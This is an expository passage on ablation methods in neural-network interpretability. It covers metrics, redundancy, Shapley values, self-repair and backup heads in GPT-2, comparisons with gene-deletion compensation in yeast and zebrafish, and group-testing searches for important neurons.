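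Averaging over sentences can hide the features that matter for each one, as it did in one of the six tasks, completing a sentence with the right name. Li and Subramani split the activations of Gemma 2 2B into more than 400,000 learned features and ablated the 256 that mattered for at least half of the sentences. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. When they instead ablated the features that mattered most for each individual sentence, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20, a very large drop. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between sentences.

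The method for estimating importance also affected the circuits. Li and Subramani used two methods, one of them the refined attribution patching from Hanna and colleagues' study. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and layers had an overlap of only 0.23, whereas attribution patching's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. An algorithm given all these circuits together might well group them by estimation method before grouping them by task.

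A unit can also be a *direction*, a fixed combination of many neurons. To ablate a direction u (scaled to length 1) in a list of activations a, a researcher subtracts the part of a that lies along it:

a − (a · u)u

Suppose two neurons jointly carry two signals, s for task 1 and d for task 2. The first neuron's activation is s + d and the second's is s − d. Later layers recover s by averaging the two activations, and d by taking half their difference. Setting either neuron to zero corrupts both signals, so the neurons have similar profiles and form one cluster that seems to serve both tasks. Ablating the direction in which both neurons rise together removes s and leaves d intact, while ablating the direction in which one rises as the other falls removes d and leaves s intact. The network therefore has two separate mechanisms, but deleting single neurons could not reveal them.

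### Loss, accuracy and the logit

The choice of metric matters too. Suppose an intact network gives the right one of two answers a probability of 0.80. Ablating one component lowers this to 0.60, and ablating another raises it to 0.95. Three common metrics describe these ablations differently:

| Metric | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy | 0 | 0 |
| Rise in loss on the right answer | 0.29 | −0.17 |
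| Distance from the intact network's predictions | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Accuracy misses both effects because the network still scores the right answer highest. It is also uninformative when a model can barely do the task. Gemma 2 2B got 51 per cent of the true-or-false logic questions right in one of Li and Subramani's tests, so an ablation could lower its score much further only by making the model systematically wrong.

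The two components have opposite effects on the loss on the right answer, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence (last row) makes them look alike because it can never be negative. Dropping the sign had a similar effect in the measures that Lange and colleagues used. Li and Janson nevertheless prefer the divergence, partly because a network may be less accurate on one task as a trade-off for doing better elsewhere. A component that makes the network slightly worse at a task still belongs in an explanation of its behavior on that task. For grouping components by function, though, a signed metric keeps apart two components that a researcher would not want to merge.

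The logit of the right answer has a sign but ignores the competing answers, which is why it exaggerated the damage in Xu's test on Pythia. Oskin (2026) found in *Through the Looking Glass* that many contributions inside a model cancel out, so the sign also matters when researchers choose which components to study. Across 18 models, the contributions that pushed against the predicted word were typically seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour. When contributions were counted by size alone, between 3,000 and 200,000 components seemed to lie behind a single prediction, but the number fell to dozens when they were measured against the net contribution. Researchers who ignore the sign when choosing components to cluster may therefore choose mostly components whose effects cancel out.

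### Repeating the clustering with a second method

A simple check is to build the failure table with two ablation methods, cluster each table separately, and report the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between the groupings. For the four invented neurons, zero ablation with Euclidean distance gives {High-1, High-2} and {Low-1, Low-2}, while mean ablation gives {High-1, Low-1} and {High-2, Low-2}. Each grouping puts two of the six pairs together, and the groupings share no pairs. The ARI is therefore (0 − 4/6) / (2 − 4/6) = −0.5, which is worse than chance.

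The ARI between methods should be compared with a baseline, because clusters can change even when the method stays the same, as Fekete and Bjerva's did in BERT. A researcher can get this baseline by first applying one method to two separate samples of inputs and computing the ARI between the results. If the baseline is 0.9, an ARI of 0.85 between methods means the choice of ablation hardly matters, while an ARI of 0.3 means many of the groups depend on that choice.

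Each method should also select its own components, since a shared preselection can create agreement. The two methods need to be different enough to disagree. Zero and mean ablation will give nearly the same groups in any layer where most neurons average close to zero, so a high ARI there shows little. Comparing mean and counterfactual ablation is a stricter test if the mean is taken over general text, because then only mean ablation removes what two versions of a problem share.

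When the groupings disagree, checking the average activations of each cluster's members can help explain why. A cluster that appears only under zero ablation, and whose members all have unusually high or low averages, probably reflects those averages. A cluster that appears under mean ablation but not under counterfactual ablation may contain neurons that identify the type of problem without helping to choose between possible answers. Such neurons could still form a module, but calling it an arithmetic module would suggest that they perform the arithmetic.

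## Backup parts, compensation and combined deletions

Whichever ablation method a researcher chooses, a component will seem useless if another component can do its job. Suppose the invented system from the worked table also has a component G, and that either F or G is enough for a fifth task:

| Deleted | Loss on task 5 (points) |
|---|---|
| F | 0 |
| G | 0 |
| F and G | 25 |

This is *redundancy*. Deleting F or G alone has no effect, so their rows contain only zeros, and no clustering algorithm can tell them from parts that really do nothing. Only the double deletion shows that the system needs at least one of the two.

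Even with a full table of double deletions, clustering may not group F and G together. Geneticists usually compare whole rows of interactions. Here F and G interact only with each other, so their rows have no partner in common and a cosine similarity of 0. A researcher looking for backups therefore has to examine individual interactions as well as the similarity of rows.

### Dividing the loss between two parts

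The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, gives each component a share of the joint loss. Imagine deleting all the components one after another in some order and noting how much further performance falls at each step. A component's Shapley value is its average step over all possible orders:

Shapley value of i = average of [loss(S and i) − loss(S)]

Here S is the set of components already removed before i. If F is removed before G, removing F has no effect and removing G lowers performance by 25 points. In the opposite order, the two effects are swapped, so each component has a Shapley value of 12.5. Repeating the calculation for every task gives F and G identical rows that are no longer empty, so an ordinary clustering algorithm will group them.

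However, the average hides how the two parts work together. Three quite different systems give the same values:

| How the task uses F and G | Loss without F | Loss without G | Loss without both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Each adds its own share | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Both are necessary | 25 | 25 | 25 | 12.5 |

Two parts can thus have the same Shapley value because they back each other up, because they contribute independently, or because they are links in one chain. Comparing the loss from removing each part alone with the loss from removing both distinguishes these cases, as the interaction score does for growth.

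A part's Shapley value also depends on the rest of the system. Suppose deleting E makes task 5 impossible. Losing F or G then matters only in the third of deletion orders where both are deleted before E, so their values drop from 12.5 to about 4.2 even though F and G themselves haven't changed.

### Duplicate genes, responses and later mutations

In living cells, deleting a gene can seem harmless because a duplicate was already doing the same job, because the cell responded to the deletion, or because a later mutation compensated for the loss.

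Many genes have a near-copy elsewhere in the genome, left over from an ancient duplication. *Role of duplicate genes in genetic robustness against null mutations* (Gu et al., 2003) estimated that duplicates compensate for at least a quarter of the yeast gene deletions that have no visible effect. Compensation was more common when the two copies had similar sequences. This evidence is less direct than deleting both copies, because genes that survive as duplicates may have been less important in the first place.

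Compensation triggered by the deletion itself is harder to recognise. Rossi and colleagues (2015) studied the zebrafish gene *egfl7* in *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*. Blocking the gene's messenger RNA with a short synthetic molecule (a knockdown) caused severe blood vessel defects, but most fish with a disabling mutation in the gene looked normal.

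The molecule did less harm when the researchers injected it into the mutants. This counts against the explanation that it had damaged something else, because that damage should have appeared in the mutants too. Several other genes were more active in the mutants but not in the knockdown fish, and some of those genes could partly make up for the knockdown.

In *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation*, El-Brolosy and colleagues (2019) proposed a trigger for compensation. A mutated gene often still produces messenger RNA, which the cell recognises as faulty and breaks down. In their experiments, this breakdown increased the activity of genes with similar sequences. Mutants that made no RNA from the gene lacked this response and had more severe defects. A small error in a gene can therefore do less harm than removing the whole gene, and a knockout study that mixes the two kinds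 of damage may put genes from the same module into different groups.

Later mutations are a problem in any collection of strains that grows for many generations. A cell with a second mutation that offsets the first will outgrow its neighbours and take over the culture. In *Genome-wide consequences of deleting any single gene*, Teng and colleagues (2013) looked for such mutations in the yeast deletion collection. Most of the strains had a second mutated gene that affected how the cells responded to nutrients or survived heat.

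When different laboratories deleted the same gene, their strains often acquired mutations in the same second gene. So matching profiles from independent strains, though normally reassuring, don't prove that the deletion alone caused them. Two strains lacking unrelated genes could also look alike because both had acquired the same second mutation. Putting the deleted gene back is a better check, because any abnormality that remains must have another cause.

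### Backup heads in GPT-2

Researchers find that removing an apparently important component from a network often reduces its performance only slightly, even though the network has no time to acquire new parts and its weights don't change.

The standard example is the name task from Li and Janson's comparison, in which a sentence mentions two people and the model has to name the one who receives something. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small does this and assigned 26 attention heads to seven classes. Three "name-mover" heads attend to the right name and copy it to the output. Other heads, called backup name-movers, normally do little of this but start copying the name when the name-movers are ablated.

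Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how well the backups work in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In the intact model, the logit of the right name was 2.57 higher than that of the other name. Ablating all three name-movers reduced this margin by only 0.28, while the direct contribution of eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name-movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much harm as the sum of their separate effects.

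A failure table built from single ablations will therefore understate the importance of both kinds of head. Performance drops only slightly when a name-mover is removed, because the backups compensate, or when a backup is removed, because the name-movers are still there.

Whole layers can compensate similarly. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) prompted a 7-billion-parameter model with unfinished factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute much more to the right answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Some later feed-forward layers that had been lowering the right answer's score lowered it less after the ablation. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the cause.

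### How much of the loss disappears

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect on ordinary text. They first calculated a head's direct effect, the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct next word. If nothing else changed, removing the head would lower the logit by that amount. The difference is the self-repair:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

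If a head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many late heads, across several families of models. The repair was usually incomplete and varied enormously from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the removed head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. They consider self-repair less of a threat to finding circuits than it might seem, because a few heads matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even after partial repair.

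That is less reassuring for clustering, which depends on the proportions of a profile. Suppose a head contributes 4 points to each of two tasks, but later heads make up for 3 of the points on task 2 when it is deleted. Its profile becomes (4, 1) instead of (4, 4). Its cosine similarity is now higher with a head that serves only task 1 (0.97) than with another head that serves both equally (0.86).

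Some of the repair involves no backup component at all. Before a transformer computes its final scores, a step called layer normalisation divides the activations by a number proportional to their overall size. Removing a head usually makes them smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. For a head whose output reaches only this last step,

change in the logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in the head's direct effect

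where r is the old divisor over the new one. Take a logit of 15, a head that adds 0.5, and an r of 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2 per cent change in the divisor hides more than half of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as only a rough indication. The rescaling also depends on the ablation method. For one head in Pythia-160M, the divisor shrank on 91 per cent of words under resample ablation, 99 per cent under mean ablation and 100 per cent under zero ablation.

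Another cause of compensation is anti-erasure. Suppose an early head raises the right word's logit by 10, and its output activates a later neuron that lowers the logit by 7. Removing the head also stops the neuron from firing, so the logit falls by 3 instead of 10. In the language model Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in more than 40 per cent of the cases examined. The neurons involved differ from text to text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for compensation on more than 16 per cent of words.

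Later components can compensate for an ablation without any learning. Each layer computes its output from what the earlier layers pass on, so changing an early activation changes the later ones in the same run. Restoring the activation reverses all of these changes exactly, which a second mutation in yeast does not do. A researcher can also block the repair by holding the later components at the values they had in the intact network. This is a better test of repair than checking whether an ablation has a large effect on the correct logit but a small effect on the loss. Xu read that pattern as a sign of redundancy in Pythia.

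It is less clear why training produces networks like this. Rushing and Nanda suggest that each layer may improve on a running guess at the next word, so a later head does a job only if no earlier head has done it. Consistent with this, some heads contribute less when the researchers add each head's own output to its input. But heads that attend to the previous word don't seem to benefit from self-repair, so the idea can't explain every case.

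### Was the backup already working?

At least part of the self-repair in GPT-2's name task comes from components that were already active, although the word "repair" suggests ones that stay idle until something breaks. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the effect to two heads that normally lower the score of the name the model is about to predict. Without the name-movers, these two heads attend to that name less and so suppress it less, whereas the backup heads attend to it more and raise its score.

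Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is generally of this standing kind. They asked four language models whether simple statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the preference for the right answer. Instead of only deleting this signal, they set it to a series of levels, or doses:

dose = (inserted value − midpoint) / (normal value − midpoint)

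The midpoint is halfway between the neuron's activations on a true statement and on its false counterpart. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, a dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, which removes the difference between true and false, and a dose of −1 replaces it with the activation from the opposite statement.

If a later component switched on only after a failure, its contribution should stay flat until the signal fell below some level and then jump. A component that always opposes the signal should change steadily, along a line:

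contribution = b + g × dose

Suppose a component contributes b + gs, where s is the strength of the signal, set to 1 in the intact model. With b = 0.2 and g = −1, it contributes −0.8 in the intact model, −0.3 at half the dose and 0.2 once the signal is gone. Deletion therefore raises its contribution by 1, which can look like recruited support even though the component follows the same rule throughout.

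Ahmad and colleagues measured 81 later components, which were neurons or fixed combinations of neurons. The slope g differed reliably from zero for 68 of them, and was negative for 52 of those. They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at the half doses. The typical error was 9 per cent of the component's range. An error this small is hard to reconcile with a sudden switch, though they concede that another smooth curve might fit as well.

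Seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2's name task also followed a line, all with negative slopes. They call such components counterweights, which can mislead, because a negative slope means only that a component contributes more as the signal weakens, not that it originally opposed the answer. In Gong and colleagues' measurements, the eight backups together already favoured the right name before any ablation, and ablation strengthened that contribution.

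Ahmad and colleagues also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the effect, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30 per cent. The two figures need not conflict, because inserting the activation from an opposite statement may leave the overall size of the activations unchanged, whereas removing a head usually shrinks them.

Differences in dose can also explain why studies disagree about how much a model compensates. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false counterpart, so the midpoint is 4. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −4, four times as far past the midpoint as a full swap. Setting it to zero on the false statement gives a dose of +4, which exaggerates the normal signal instead of removing it. Two tasks can therefore show different amounts of repair only because zero lies in a different place relative to each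 task's normal activations.

The evidence for standing opposition comes from one true-or-false question format and one name task, so it is too early to say whether the effect also occurs in longer answers.

### Removing the main parts first

A researcher who already knows the main components can look for their backups without trying every pair. Gong and colleagues remove the main set, then score each remaining head by how much its importance grows:

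growth = effect of ablating the head without the main set − effect of ablating it with the main set present

GPT-2 has 144 heads, so setting aside the three name-movers left 141 candidates, and each batch of text required 284 runs. Testing every pair of heads would take 10,296 runs, and deleting a pair that included one name-mover would still leave the other two in place.

The growth score ranked a known backup above another, randomly chosen head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. Gong and colleagues then repeated the search after removing other sets of three heads from similar layers, chosen to do about as much damage. The success rate fell to 40 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, so damage of that size isn't enough by itself to reveal the backups.

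To check that the highest-ranked heads compensated for the loss of the name-movers, they removed the name-movers and held the top eight heads at their original outputs. This lowered the margin by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads. Another check, in which they ablated the top eight outright and compared the damage with that from ablating the eight known backups, was less convincing. The margins differed by 0.99, not much less than the 1.24 for random heads, although the predictions as a whole matched considerably better.

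Grouping heads by joint activity found the known backups almost as well, with a 93 per cent success rate. Activity can therefore reveal candidates that single deletions miss. But ablating the eight heads this method ranked highest matched the effect of losing the real backups less closely than ablating random heads did.

The growth score predicts repair only weakly outside this well-studied circuit. It correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests on four types of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also needs a main set to remove, which someone exploring an unfamiliar network may not have.

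### The cost of trying every pair

A system with n components has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which means 499,500 double ablations for 1,000 attention heads and about 200 million double knockouts for 20,000 genes, nearly nine times as many as in the yeast map. At one second per run, ablating every pair of heads would take about six days. A function with three interchangeable parts shows no loss until all three are removed, and testing every set of three heads would take more than five years.

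Sampling is one way to reduce the number of runs. Keinan and colleagues (2004) introduced MSA in *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks*, and Zavaglia and colleagues later tested it on simulated stroke deficits. MSA estimates Shapley values from a limited number of combined deletions, for instance by averaging over random orders. In any one order, removing F lowers performance by either 0 or 25 points. After 100 orders, the average will typically be within about 1.25 points of the true value of 12.5. For 144 heads, 100 orders take at most 14,400 runs per task, and the same runs provide estimates for every head.

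Sampling removal orders works less well when many parts share a job. If ten components were interchangeable, removing one would impair the system only if the other nine were already gone. That would happen in only one order out of ten, so 100 orders would give a much less certain estimate relative to its size. The method also depends on the assumption that a badly damaged system is informative about the intact one. On average, half of the other components are removed before the one being measured, and a language model in that state may fail for reasons unrelated to that component.

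In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) studied a network that played a simple arcade game. It was small enough for them to lesion its parts exhaustively, both singly and in combination, rather than sample. Lesioning one element at a time gave biased estimates of what the elements contributed, and combined lesions revealed important details that single lesions had not revealed. Nobody can run the same exhaustive check on a large model.

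Group testing reduces the number of ablations in another way, by deleting many components at once. If deleting a group does no harm, the researcher rules out all its members. Otherwise, the researcher splits the group in half and tests each half. Group testing takes 21 ablations to find one important neuron among 1,024, instead of 1,024. With k important neurons among N, the number of ablations grows roughly in proportion to k log(N/k) + k.

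Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, used this approach to find neurons behind arithmetic and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to give harmful answers). They looked for neurons that, when ablated alone, changed the outcome on at least 20 per cent of a set of examples. Where they could also ablate every candidate separately for comparison, the group search found 66 per cent of these neurons with 2.14 per cent as many ablations. It found 97 per cent of the neurons whose ablation changed at least half of the outcomes.

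The search assumes that an important neuron's effect remains visible when the rest of its group is missing too. This held fairly well for neurons needed to get sums right, but not for neurons whose removal corrected wrong sums. In the model Qwen2-7B, the search found only 11 of the 168 neurons of the second kind, probably because removing a large group seldom improves an answer, even if removing one of its members would.

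Sovrano and colleagues were looking for single strong neurons, so their search would also miss F and G. A group containing both would fail the test, but once a split had separated them, each half would pass and the search would stop. A researcher could treat that pattern as a clue instead. Suppose 16 components include one backup pair, and the first split separates F from G:

1. Deleting all 16 costs 25 points, and deleting either half costs nothing (three tests).
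2. With F's half deleted, repeatedly halving the other half identifies G (three tests).
3. With only G deleted, repeatedly halving F's half identifies F (three tests).

This takes nine tests instead of the 120 needed to test every pair, but it works only if the other 14 components can be deleted without harm. In a real network they usually can't, so the groups would have to be small, or consist of components whose deletion had already shown no effect, both alone and together with the neighbours of their likely partners.

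Wiring information could help researchers choose the groups. Ahmad and colleagues compared the output weights of each model's main neurons with the input weights of later components. The closer the match, the more strongly the later component tended to respond when the signal changed (rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82). The match doesn't predict whether a component will compensate for the loss or add to it, so researchers still have to ablate the most promising pairs.
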